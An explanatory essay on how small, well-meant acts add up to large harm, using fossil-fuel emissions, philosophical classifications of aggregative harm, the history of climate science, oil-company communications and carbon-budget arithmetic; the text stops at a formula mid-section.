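# How well-meant actions add up to large harm: fossil fuels as a model for judging technologies

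## What additive harm is, and why fossil fuels are the standard example

Additive harm is harm that grows with the sum of many actors' contributions, none of which would matter much alone. Writers on the subject most often use the example of climate change, which comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas. Many of the contributions to it are as ordinary as heating a house.

In North Kazakhstan, a region without gas pipelines, 99% of detached rural houses burned solid fuel in 2018, nearly always coal, often with some firewood. The figure comes from *Solid fuel use by Kazakh households*, the International Energy Agency's report on a national household survey. Across the country, homes that used coal burned 5.2 tonnes a year in towns and 5.6 tonnes in the countryside, over a heating season of 143 to 222 days, depending on the region. The coal kept families warm and, in many homes, also heated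 the stove they cooked on.

Burning a short ton of coal in a home or business gives off about 1,736 kilograms of carbon dioxide (CO2), according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Carbon Dioxide Emissions Coefficients* (2024). That is 1.9 tonnes of CO2 per metric tonne of coal, so the Kazakh household emits roughly 10 tonnes a year, though the coefficient is American and Kazakh coal will differ somewhat. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual count by an international team of scientists, projects in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) that the world will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels in 2026. If the family let the stove go out for a whole winter, they would freeze, and the world's total would fall by one part in 3.8 billion.

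"Nearly harmless" here refers only to the effect on the climate. Wood and coal fires in homes are also a major source of air pollution in most New Zealand towns, and coal fires give off 58–75% more fine particles than wood burners, according to *Use of Coal as a Source of Home Heating* (2011), from Environmental Health Indicators for New Zealand. Smoke adds up too, but over a town and a winter, and the people who make it also breathe it.

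### The arithmetic

Suppose that 1,000 people can each do something that gives them a benefit of 10 but causes 15 of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000. Someone who acts alone bears 0.015 of the damage and ends up 9.985 better off. If everybody acts, each person still gains 10 but bears 0.015 of damage from each of the 1,000 acts, or 15 in total, and ends up 5 worse off than if nobody had acted.

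| People who act | Each person who acts nets | Each person who abstains nets | The whole group nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.985 | −0.015 | −5 |
| 300 | 5.5 | −4.5 | −1,500 |
| 667 | −0.005 | −10.005 | −3,335 |
| 1,000 | −5 | (nobody abstains) | −5,000 |

The group loses 5 with every act, including the first. The people who act do not notice for a long time, because until two thirds of the group have joined in, they are still better off than if nobody had acted, while those who abstain bear the loss. Acting still benefits the individual after that point, because whatever the other 999 people do, a person gains 9.985 by starting to act and loses 9.985 by stopping.

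In general, an act gives one person a benefit *b* and does total damage *h*, shared equally among *N* people including that person. The individual gains when *b* is greater than *h*/*N*, and the group loses when *h* is greater than *b*. Both happen when *b* lies between *h*/*N* and *h*, a range that widens as *N* grows. If the damage is 15, the range is 7.5 to 15 for two people and 0.015 to 15 for 1,000. When eight billion people share the same damage, almost any benefit is enough for the individual to gain.

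Economists call the 14.985 that falls on the other 999 people an externality, meaning harm that an act does to people other than the one who chose it. The situation is a collective action problem because everyone would be better off if everyone held back, but each person has a reason of their own not to.

An additive harm can be large without leaving the group worse off on balance. If each act in the example did 8 of damage instead of 15, universal acting would still cause 8,000 of damage, but everybody would be 2 better off. Whether people should stop therefore depends on what they get in exchange as well as on the size of the harm. Emitting 10 tonnes of CO2 from a stove in a Kazakh January brings a different benefit from emitting 10 tonnes on holiday flights. The example also assumes that the damage is spread evenly, but warming does more damage in some places than in others, and some of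 it will fall on people who are not yet alive. Those who burn the fuel may therefore bear even less than *h*/*N*, which strengthens the incentive to burn it, and some of them may come out ahead even when everybody burns.

### Well-meant actions

The individual in the example considers only their own gains and losses. A decent person who counted everybody's losses would weigh 10 against 15 and abstain. Selfishness could therefore explain the damage, but it is often the wrong explanation. A well-meant action is one that a person takes for a benefit they reasonably value, with no aim to harm. Whether the person knows of the harm varies a good deal among such actions.

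Some people burn fossil fuels without knowing that CO2 warms the planet. A family can burn coal for generations without hearing this, and for part of the history of fossil fuels nobody knew it.

Others know about the harm but think their own share is too small to matter. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky (2023) gives the example of a commuter who wonders whether taking public transport today instead of driving will make the harms of climate change any less severe, and finds it hard to believe that it will. Such a person may care a great deal about climate change and doubt only that her trip affects it.

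Other people know about the harm but have no affordable alternative, which can explain large differences in fuel use. In Mangistau, a western region of Kazakhstan with a gas network, no detached rural houses burned solid fuel, compared with 95–99% in the regions without pipelines. But in Kyzylorda the share was 95% even though the region had a pipeline. The IEA suggests that possible reasons are poverty and the cost of the connection, a gas boiler and the gas itself.

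The distinction matters because the remedies differ. People who don't know about the harm may act differently once they are told. The commuter already knows, so she needs either an argument that her trip counts or some assurance that others will stop too. None of this will help the family in Kyzylorda much without a cheaper way to keep warm. A household can also learn about the harm over the years while its stove and its reasons for lighting it stay the same.

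### From burning to warming

Coal, oil and gas consist largely of carbon, which combines with oxygen when burned to form CO2, a gas that traps heat. Plants, soils and the sea absorb some of it. Over the past six decades, the atmosphere has gained an amount of CO2 each year equal to about 44% of that year's human emissions, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, written by Allan, Arias and colleagues for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. About half of any one year's CO2 has left the atmosphere after 30 years, according to *Carbon Dioxide Residence Time in the Atmosphere* (2023), but 10 to 30% stays for many thousands of years, a scientist told the Australian news agency AAP for its fact-check *Carbon atmospheric residence claim is full of gas*. New emissions therefore add to what remains of earlier ones, and the accumulated total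 is called a stock. In 2025 it stood at 426.8 parts per million of the air, or 153% of its 1750 level, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026).

Allan and colleagues write that warming is roughly proportional to the total CO2 that people have ever released, so temperatures level off only when net emissions reach zero. Smaller yearly emissions still add to that total. Fossil emissions are expected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, projects that the atmospheric concentration of CO2 will rise by another 2.2 parts per million that year.

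Fossil fuels are the standard example of additive harm in large part because few other additive harms are measured so well. A tonne of CO2 from a stove has the same effect in the atmosphere as a tonne from a power station, so emissions from very different sources can be added together. Scientists estimate total emissions every year, broken down by fuel and by country, and instruments have directly measured the concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere since 1958.

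### Kahn's three types

In the 1,000-person example, the total damage of 15,000 is simply the sum of the 15 that each act does. Many of the cases that trouble philosophers do not work like this. The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, starts from aggregative harm in general, which is a morally problematic outcome of many distinct acts that nobody coordinated. That excludes what a company or a conspiracy does, since its members decide together or at least act with a shared intention. It also excludes cases where one contributor is plainly responsible. If a terrorist blows up a lecture hall, the administrator who assigned the room and the lecturer who sent the students into it also contributed to the outcome, but the terrorist is clearly the one responsible.

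Kahn defines a harm as *essentially* aggregative if the badness of the outcome is "more than the sum of the wrongful harm" attributable to the individual acts. Sometimes the acts do harm only in combination, and in other cases each does a little damage alone but together they do more than the sum of those damages.

The total harm can exceed the sum of the differences made by each act when damage has a threshold. For example, acts might do no damage until 700 people have acted, and then 15,000 in damage at once. If 1,000 people act, each can truthfully say that the other 999 would have acted anyway and the damage would have been the same. The differences made by each act then add up to zero, even though the total damage is 15,000.

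The word "wrongful" in the definition blurs the border of Kahn's category of essentially aggregative harm, because people can disagree about which harms are wrongful. In the plain-sum example, the harms of the single acts add up to the total, so the example seems to fall outside the category. But for someone who sees nothing wrong in imposing a harm of 0.015 on each of 1,000 people, the sum of *wrongful* harms is zero, and the example falls inside it.

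Kahn sorts these harms into three types. The example with the 700th act is a **threshold case**, in which acts add to some variable and harm begins when it passes a certain level. Her own example, a seminar discussion, has two thresholds because it suffers if the group is too small or too large. For Kahn, the level of the variable matters, not the number of acts, so contributors can differ in size, as a stove and a power station do. She also allows for mixed cases, where every contribution makes things a little worse and certain levels make them much worse.

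In an **insignificant difference case** there is no such level. No single contribution changes the harm noticeably, though large changes in the total do. The best-known example is the philosopher Derek Parfit's "harmless torturers". Kahn uses Shelly Kagan's version, in which a thousand people each turn a dial that slightly raises the current through a victim. The victim ends up in severe pain but cannot feel the difference any single turn makes. Gentrification may be an everyday case. No single affluent newcomer drives out a district's poorer residents, and there seems to be nothing wrong with moving somewhere cheap and pleasant, but enough newcomers will raise rents beyond what those residents can afford and cause the shops to be replaced. Kahn acknowledges that it is disputed whether any real case has quite this form, and Kagan is among those who have questioned it.

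In a **compound case**, harm requires contributions of different kinds. Kahn imagines a lake into which twenty people release chemical A, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but the three react to make a gas that kills six people. Any amount of each is enough, so the number of deaths does not rise with more contributors, which makes this a borderline case of additive harm. Her real example is the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of why working-class single mothers in American cities are so exposed to homelessness. Government rules, zoning decisions, landlords' policies, common attitudes and the choices of businesses and consumers all contribute, and there is no reason to treat one of them as the culprit and the rest as background.

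Kahn uses the three types to work out what individuals owe to the people at risk. The types are just as useful for classifying climate change, though experts disagree about which one fits. Kahn treats it as a complex threshold case, with several tipping points at unknown levels. She notes that others class it as an insignificant difference case or as something closer to a compound case.

Nefsky, following Kagan, distinguishes the "underlying dimension", which is what the acts add to, from the harm that people care about. For the climate, the underlying dimension is the amount of greenhouse gas in the air, which the Kazakh household certainly changes. If the year's rise is divided in proportion to emissions, the household's 10 tonnes raise the concentration by about half a billionth of one part per million. The disagreement is about what effect, if any, this added gas has on people's suffering.

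The evidence favours simple addition for the step from emissions to temperature, since warming rises roughly in line with total emissions. Based on the models they describe, Allan and colleagues expect even thawing permafrost to release more and more gas as the world warms, with no single temperature at which warming starts to run away, though many people imagine there is one. There could still be thresholds elsewhere in the climate, or in the damage that warming does to harvests and coastal defences.

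How much harm the family with the stove does depends on which classification is correct. If climate damage is a plain sum, the family's 10 tonnes do a small amount of harm, spread in tiny portions across a very large number of people. If damage comes in thresholds, the 10 tonnes almost certainly do no harm, but have a remote chance of doing a great deal. If climate change is an insignificant difference case, neither the family's emissions nor anyone else's make anybody worse off.

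## The historical record: what people intended and what they knew

The family in North Kazakhstan means no harm by burning coal to keep warm, but others who have mined, sold and burned fossil fuels may not have meant as well. What people wanted from fossil fuels and what they knew about warming both changed a great deal between the first steam pumps and the climate treaty of 1992.

### What people wanted from the fuel

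English townspeople turned to coal when firewood became scarce and expensive. Coal supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in the 1560s and more than nine tenths in the 1850s, according to the historian E. A. Wrigley (2010), in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*. Energy use per head rose about fivefold over that period. Wrigley also calculated that growing enough wood each year to match the heat from the coal in use by 1850 would have taken about 48 million acres, one and a half times the area of England.

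Other uses of fossil fuels followed. From 1712, Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines, which let miners dig deeper. From the 1850s, kerosene lit homes that had relied on candles or whale oil. *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), by the economists Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, calculated that a given amount of light in Britain cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, though better lamps accounted for much of the fall. Fossil fuels also powered railways, cars and power stations. Factories make synthetic fertiliser from nitrogen in the air and hydrogen, which usually comes from natural gas or coal. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008), by Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues, estimated that nitrogen fertiliser was feeding 48% of the world's people.

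Over the same two centuries, people became much richer and lived much longer. World income per head, adjusted for inflation, rose about fourteenfold between 1820 and 2018, according to the Maddison Project, a database of historical incomes. Life expectancy at birth rose from roughly 30 years in 1800 to 73 today. Fossil fuels supplied under 2% of the world's energy in 1800 and supply about 80% now.

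Historians disagree about how much coal contributed to economic growth. Wrigley thinks that an economy that relied on each year's plant growth would soon have stopped growing. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke, 2021) compares European cities near coalfields with cities far from them, before and after coal-burning technologies spread, and attributes at least 60% of the growth in city populations between 1750 and 1900 to coal. But *Coal and the Industrial Revolution* (Gregory Clark and David Jacks, 2007) concludes that England's coal reserves added a negligible amount to incomes, because landowners could charge only low rents for coal in the ground. *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (Nick von Tunzelmann, 1978) puts the gain from steam engines at about 0.2% of national income in 1800.

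These estimates conflict less than they seem to. In 1800 steam still drove few machines, so an estimate for that year misses most of what came later. Estimates based on city populations may overstate coal's effect, because some of the people who moved to the coalfields would have prospered elsewhere.

Fossil fuels probably contributed less to longer lives than to higher incomes. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development* (1975), the demographer Samuel Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10–25% of the gain in world life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines and better sanitation, which also reached countries that stayed poor.

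Even so, the benefit was large, and for most of this time nobody had a cheap replacement. Hydropower worked only where there were suitable rivers, and the first nuclear power stations opened in the 1950s. Solar panels cost $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, after inflation, according to Max Roser (2020), in *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?*

Warmth and light were not the only motives for burning coal. The historian Andreas Malm (2016) argues in *Fossil Capital* that British cotton manufacturers switched from water wheels to steam engines while water power was still plentiful and cheaper. A steam engine could be installed in a town, where workers were easy to find and replace, whereas the owner of a mill on a remote river often had to house the workers and could not easily dismiss them. If Malm is right, the owners chose steam partly to gain power over their workers.

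The owners could also see the smoke. John Evelyn complained to the king about London's coal smoke in his 1661 pamphlet *Fumifugium*. *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy* (Beach and Hanlon, 2018) estimates that industrial coal use explains about a third of the gap in death rates between town and country in mid-nineteenth-century Britain. The argument that early coal burners were innocent therefore applies only to warming.

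### When warming looked like a benefit

In 1856 the American scientist Eunice Foote found by experiment that CO2 absorbs the sun's heat very well, and she predicted that more of it would warm the Earth, according to the magazine Physics World. Three years later the Irish physicist John Tyndall showed that CO2 absorbs infrared radiation, the kind of heat the ground gives off.

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), that doubling the CO2 in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6°C, about twice today's central estimate. He was looking for the cause of the ice ages and regarded this kind of work as a hobby, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Svante Arrhenius*. He expected the doubling to take 1,000 years, according to *The Sky is Rising!* (Archer and Pierrehumbert, 2011). In *Worlds in the Making*,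 a 1908 book for general readers, he hoped the increase in CO2 would bring "ages with more equable and better climates" and bigger harvests.

Callendar, a steam engineer and spare-time meteorologist, was the first person to argue that the warming had already begun, according to Raw Story's *How the burning of fossil fuels was linked to a warming world* (2013). In *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938), he estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of CO2 to the air in half a century and that three quarters of it was still there. People now release 150 billion tons about every four years. Callendar calculated that the gas was warming the world by 0.003°C a year. Readings from 200 weather stations showed an actual rise of 0.005°C a year, so CO2 would account for a little over half of it.

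Callendar expected skepticism, and wrote that few people would admit that human activities "could have any influence upon phenomena of so vast a scale", a line that Nautilus reprints. The fellows of the Royal Meteorological Society found his work interesting but not conclusive, according to *A brief history of climate science* in The Conversation. They had some reason for doubt. Archer and Pierrehumbert write that human influence did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s, so although Callendar was right about how CO2 warms the planet, he was probably wrong that he was already seeing it happen.

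Like Arrhenius, Callendar thought the warming would be beneficial. He expected it to help crops in colder regions and to delay "the return of the deadly glaciers".

Arrhenius and Callendar both understood that CO2 adds up, and Arrhenius even overestimated how much warming a given amount would cause. But both misjudged how many other people would burn fuel, and how soon, which no one can learn from looking at one person's fuel use. Callendar assumed that yearly emissions would stay constant, which made warming seem slow, and a little warming over many centuries is easy to welcome. Archer and Pierrehumbert point out that emissions have instead grown exponentially from his day to ours.

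### From a curiosity to a warning

Scientists still had to find out whether the CO2 would stay in the air. In *Carbon Dioxide Exchange Between Atmosphere and Ocean*, Roger Revelle and Hans Suess (1957) used carbon isotopes to estimate that a CO2 molecule spends about ten years in the air before it dissolves in the sea. This suggested that the sea had already taken up most of the CO2 from fuel. But they also found that the chemistry of seawater limits further uptake, so the CO2 in the air must rise by about 10% for the dissolved carbon to rise by 1%. They thought the build-up was still small but could become significant if fuel use kept growing exponentially, and they wrote that people were carrying out a "large scale geophysical experiment".

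As a young researcher, Charles David Keeling spent 18 months in 1955 and 1956 sampling the air in forests, deserts and mountains across the western United States. *Big Oil knew about climate change far earlier than we thought* describes how he crawled out of his sleeping bag several times a night to take samples. In March 1958 he began continuous measurements on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, where the air held about 315 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Within a few years, his measurements settled the matter by showing clearly that the level was rising.

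In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers sent him *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, in which a panel under Revelle warned that by 2000 the air might hold about 25% more CO2, enough to cause measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate that could harm people. The panel discussed scattering reflective particles over the oceans as a remedy, at a cost of about $500 million a year, but did not propose burning less fuel. Naomi Oreskes, Colleen Lanier-Christensen and other historians argue that the lawmakers who wrote the Clean Air Act also knew of the link between fossil fuels and climate, according to Harvard Gazette's *Did lawmakers know role of fossil fuels in climate change* (2024). Lanier-Christensen said climate science and air pollution were "very much intertwined" at that time.

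In 1979, a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney for the US National Academy of Sciences compared computer models of the climate and estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The scientists could not say when the warming would become visible, because the oceans would delay it. Verner Suomi wrote in the foreword to their report that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late.

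The first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in 1990, found that holding long-lived greenhouse gases at that year's levels would require immediate emissions cuts of more than 60%, according to The Conversation's *The IPCC's calls for emissions cuts have gone unheeded for too long*. Governments had this warning when they adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change two years later. They committed themselves to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate and agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay.

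As late as 2007 and 2008, 40% of adults worldwide had never heard of climate change, according to Gallup polls in 119 countries. In some developing countries the figure was above 65%, according to Tien Ming Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Predictors of public climate change awareness and risk perception around the world*.

### What the oil companies knew and said

The oil industry followed the science from early on. In 1954 scientists privately briefed the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, and industry money helped pay for Keeling's sampling trips. When the 1965 report came out, the API's president, Frank Ikard, repeated its climate warning in a speech to members. The speech is one of 101 documents in *Climate Fraud 101*, a collection by the Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group that supports lawsuits against the companies.

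The most careful work on what a single company knew is about Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these documents contained a total of 16 projections of future temperature, dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and the other four came from outside the company.

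They then compared the warming in each projection, from its publication to 2019, with the warming thermometers recorded. Ten of the 16 projections matched within the margin of error. Some of the misses came from wrong guesses about future CO2 rather than from the physics. When the researchers allowed for this, 12 matched. They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming that temperatures will not change.

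| | Exxon and ExxonMobil | Academic and government models |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | 16, from 1977–2003 | 18, from 1970–2007 |
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C | 0.19°C |
| Average skill score | 67% | 69% |

Exxon's earliest warming projection, from 1977, was far too high. But its scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and in 1995 the IPCC announced that it had detected this warming. Exxon knew about as much as university scientists did and had no secret proof.

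Exxon's leaders told the public something different. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on unproven models or "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Two years later, Tillerson said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of CO2 would differ from those of 450. Exxon scientists had estimated the difference in warming at 1.3°C in a 1982 graph.

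An earlier, broader study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017), compared the company's public statements with its research by sorting 187 documents according to their position on climate change. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers accepted that climate change was real and human-caused. Of the company's paid opinion pieces in newspapers, 12% accepted this and 81% expressed doubt.

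ExxonMobil rejects all of this. In a statement on its website, it called the 2017 study "inaccurate and preposterous", described its authors as activists, and maintained that the company's statements had been consistent with its understanding of the science. *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, a journal article by an ExxonMobil vice-president (Swarup, 2020), disputed the method, and Supran and Oreskes (2020) replied. After the 2023 study, a spokesman, Todd Spitler, said that critics were recasting "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign, Common Dreams reported. He also told reporters that the company's climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed, according to Scientific American's *Exxon’s Own Models Predicted Global Warming*.

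Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers that anyone could look up, so the company did not hide its science. But its leaders can still be faulted for telling a mass audience something that their own researchers' work contradicted. A chief executive on television reaches millions of people, far more than the few hundred specialists reached by a paper on ocean heat storage.

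Before the merger, Mobil placed the newspaper pieces while Exxon did most of the early internal research, so for those years Supran and Oreskes's 2017 study was partly comparing two companies. This weakness does not affect the evidence about Raymond, who ran Exxon from 1993, or about anything said after the 1999 merger. Critics also point out that Oreskes once consulted for a law firm that is suing oil companies. The firm says it paid her for three and a half hours of work in 2017, and Supran and colleagues state in the 2023 study that the firm had no part in their research, as Scientific American reported.

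People at Exxon held different views. Ed Garvey, who measured CO2 for the company in the late 1970s, told reporters that nobody tried to steer the research. He was disappointed by the later advertisements, which he blamed on a corporate "two-headedness".

In 2021 undercover activists filmed Keith McCoy, an ExxonMobil lobbyist, saying, "Did we aggressively fight against some of the science? Yes" (quoted in DeSmog's *In Their Own Words*, 2021). He added that this was not illegal and that the company was looking after its investments and shareholders. ExxonMobil disowned the remarks.

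*New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that court filings by the attorney general of Massachusetts in 2026 revealed new details of ExxonMobil's internal deliberations. One filing quotes Joseph Weissman, who worked on the company's programme to make fuel from algae. Under oath, Weissman called a press release about the programme "patently false" and said that he had told the company so, according to the opinion piece *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (Regunberg, 2026). The state chose the extracts, and a court has yet to assess them.

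Exxon was not alone. Supran and colleagues date awareness to the 1960s in the coal industry, to the 1970s at the electric utilities, Ford, General Motors and the French oil company Total, and to the 1980s at Shell. The historian Benjamin Franta and two colleagues concluded from documents and interviews that Total worked with Exxon to spread doubt, as Franta writes in The Conversation's *What Big Oil knew about climate change, in its own words*. The article also describes a private Exxon study from 1979 on how to avoid dangerous warming. According to the study, fossil fuel pollution could start to fall in the 1990s if the industry turned to renewable energy at once. This would have been very expensive at 1979 prices, but Exxon's managers knew that the option existed.

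### Which actors fit, period by period

Most of the CO2 that industry has released is recent. By the end of 2014, the total was about 1,480 billion tonnes, of which 743 billion dated from 1988 or later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Global Warming Fact* (2014). Another twelve years at about 37 billion tonnes each bring the share since 1988 to about 62%, and the share since 1990 to just under 60%. Including CO2 from cleared forests lowers the share, because much of it is older. On that count, 42% of the emissions from 1850 to 2019 came after 1989, according to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, and extending the count to 2026 raises the share to about 48%.

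| Period | Share of industrial CO2 so far | Who fits the model of well-meant harm | Who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1938 | about 8% | Everyone, as far as warming goes | Nobody |
| 1939–1987 | about 30% | Households, and most firms and governments | Hard to name anyone |
| Since 1988 | about 62% | Most households, and some firms and governments | Those who spread doubt that they had reason to think false |

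The first row is easy to judge, because the few people who had thought about warming expected it to be pleasant. The companies are the difficult case in the middle period. Their managers knew of a serious risk and kept selling, and in 1980 the API was still calling for decades of growth in coal, oil and gas. But presidents and members of Congress had heard the same warnings, customers wanted the fuel, and Exxon was paying for research and letting its scientists publish it. Selling a useful product despite a known risk of uncertain size can still be well-meant, though how much the knowledge adds to the seller's responsibility is a separate question.

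After 1988, the model fits some actors better than others. It fits households that had never heard of climate change, and also those that knew about it but could not afford another way to keep warm. Governments are harder to classify. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The senators knew about the risk and were protecting their constituents' jobs, a reasonable aim, even though most of the people who would bear the damage could not vote in their elections.

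Executives who publicly denied what their own scientists had told them do not fit the model of well-meant actions adding up to harm. They may have wished the climate no harm, and McCoy gave an ordinary motive, looking after shareholders. But misleading people wrongs them, whatever happens to the climate. Companies that worked through trade associations also acted together, and Kahn's definition of aggregative harm excludes what people do by agreement.

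The CO2 still came from billions of stoves, engines and power stations whose owners mostly meant no harm, but the campaign helps explain why some of them were ignorant of the harm. In 2000, in a report under Raymond's name, ExxonMobil wrote that science was "not now able to confirm" that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. A driver who believed this and kept driving meant well, and was mistaken partly because ExxonMobil had misled her. Nobody knows how many such drivers there were, or how much sooner governments would have acted without the campaign.

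## Measurement: how emissions add up and how much harm one share does

Every driver who fills a tank adds to the world's CO2 emissions, which scientists estimate each year. People will release about 43.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, more than in any earlier year, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Fossil fuels and cement account for 38.2 billion tonnes of this. The other 5.1 billion come from changes in land use, such as clearing forests and draining peat.

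Scientists know fossil emissions much more precisely than land-use emissions, because fuel is metered and taxed, while the carbon released by a burning forest has to be estimated. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) puts fossil emissions in 2025 at 10.5 billion tonnes of carbon, give or take 0.5, and land-use emissions at 1.2 billion, give or take 0.7. (A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2.)

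Fossil emissions are projected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. The projected fall comes mostly from oil, after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz, while emissions from coal are still growing. Although emissions are falling in dozens of countries, the world total, including land use, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

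### Where the CO2 goes

Over the past decade, land absorbed 22% of human emissions and the ocean 27%, according to CSIRO, leaving about half in the air. The share left in the air can vary widely from year to year. Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Carbon Budget 2025* that the air gained 7.9 billion tonnes of carbon in 2024, about two thirds of that year's emissions. They attribute this mainly to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that brings drought and fire to tropical forests. In 2025 people emitted slightly more, but the air gained only 4.4 billion tonnes because the land's uptake had recovered.

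The carbon accounts do not balance exactly. In 2024 the measured rise in the air plus the estimated uptake by land and sea exceeded estimated emissions by 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon, so at least one of the estimates was wrong. Averaged over 1959–2025, estimated emissions were the larger side, by 0.6 billion tonnes a year. Errors of this size matter when studying a particular forest in a particular year, but much less for the long-term growth of carbon in the air, which instruments measure directly.

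People remove very little CO2 from the air. New trees offset about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation. Newer methods, such as machines that filter CO2 from the air, remove less in a year than 30 minutes of fossil emissions add, according to the Global Carbon Budget.

Scientists can therefore estimate how much more CO2 people can release before warming passes a chosen level. They call this amount the remaining carbon budget. For an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, the budget is 150 billion tonnes, which would last about three and a half years at the 2026 rate of emissions. For 1.7°C it is 510 billion tonnes, or 12 years, and for 2°C it is 1,035 billion tonnes, or 24 years.

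### From tonnes to degrees

These budgets depend on a single number, the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE. It is the warming caused per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 released, and it makes the calculation a multiplication:

warming from CO2 = TCRE × cumulative emissions

The IPCC's best estimate of TCRE is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. *Sensitivity of climate to cumulative carbon emissions* gives a theoretical estimate of 1.5°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, give or take 0.7°C, or 0.41°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2.

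| Who emits | CO2 released | Warming at 0.45°C | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, one tonne | 1 tonne | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C | 2.7–6.3 × 10⁻¹³ °C |
| A Kazakh household, one winter | 10 tonnes | 4.5 × 10⁻¹² °C | 2.7–6.3 × 10⁻¹² °C |
| Everyone, 2026 | 43.3 billion tonnes | 0.02°C | 0.012–0.027°C |
| Everyone since 1850 | about 2,700 billion tonnes | 1.2°C | 0.7–1.7°C |

The last row gives 1.2°C of warming from CO2, which can be compared with observation. Friedlingstein and colleagues put total human-caused warming in 2024 at 1.36°C, which is a little higher because methane and other gases also warm the planet.

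The warming in the first row is too small to measure, because the weather moves the world's average temperature by far more than that from one hour to the next. The figure comes from dividing the effect of a very large quantity of emissions, which is valid only if the effect is proportional to the quantity. Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission*, found that the warming typically peaks about ten years after the emission. Most of it then lasts for centuries.

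Warming rises in a nearly straight line with total CO₂ emissions, so no single tonne is more to blame than another. Removing a tonne that a Newcomen engine released in 1750 would lower today's temperature by about as much as removing a tonne that a car released in 2010. If emissions continue at the present rate, around 2030 somebody will release the tonne that takes the total past the 1.5°C budget. That tonne will warm the planet by 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C, like those before it, and it would have fitted within the budget if anybody since 1750 had emitted one tonne less.

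### Why the line is nearly straight

The straight line is surprising because each added tonne of CO2 traps less heat than the one before. CO2 absorbs heat radiation only at certain wavelengths, and the CO2 already in the air absorbs most of the radiation it can at the strongest of these. Each doubling of the concentration therefore traps roughly the same extra heat. An extra part per million of CO2 traps about a third less today than it did in 1750.

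The ocean makes up for most of this. It absorbs about 90% of the heat the planet gains. When warming begins, the deep water is cold and draws a lot of heat away from the surface. As the deep water warms, it draws less, so more of the heat that the CO2 traps warms the surface.

MacDougall and Friedlingstein (2015), in *The Origin and Limits of the Near Proportionality between Climate Warming*, put the two effects into one formula for a world that emits carbon at a constant rate:

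*T* = (*R*/*λ*) × ln(1 + *aE*/*C*) × 1/(1 + √(*r*/(*φλ*²*E*)))

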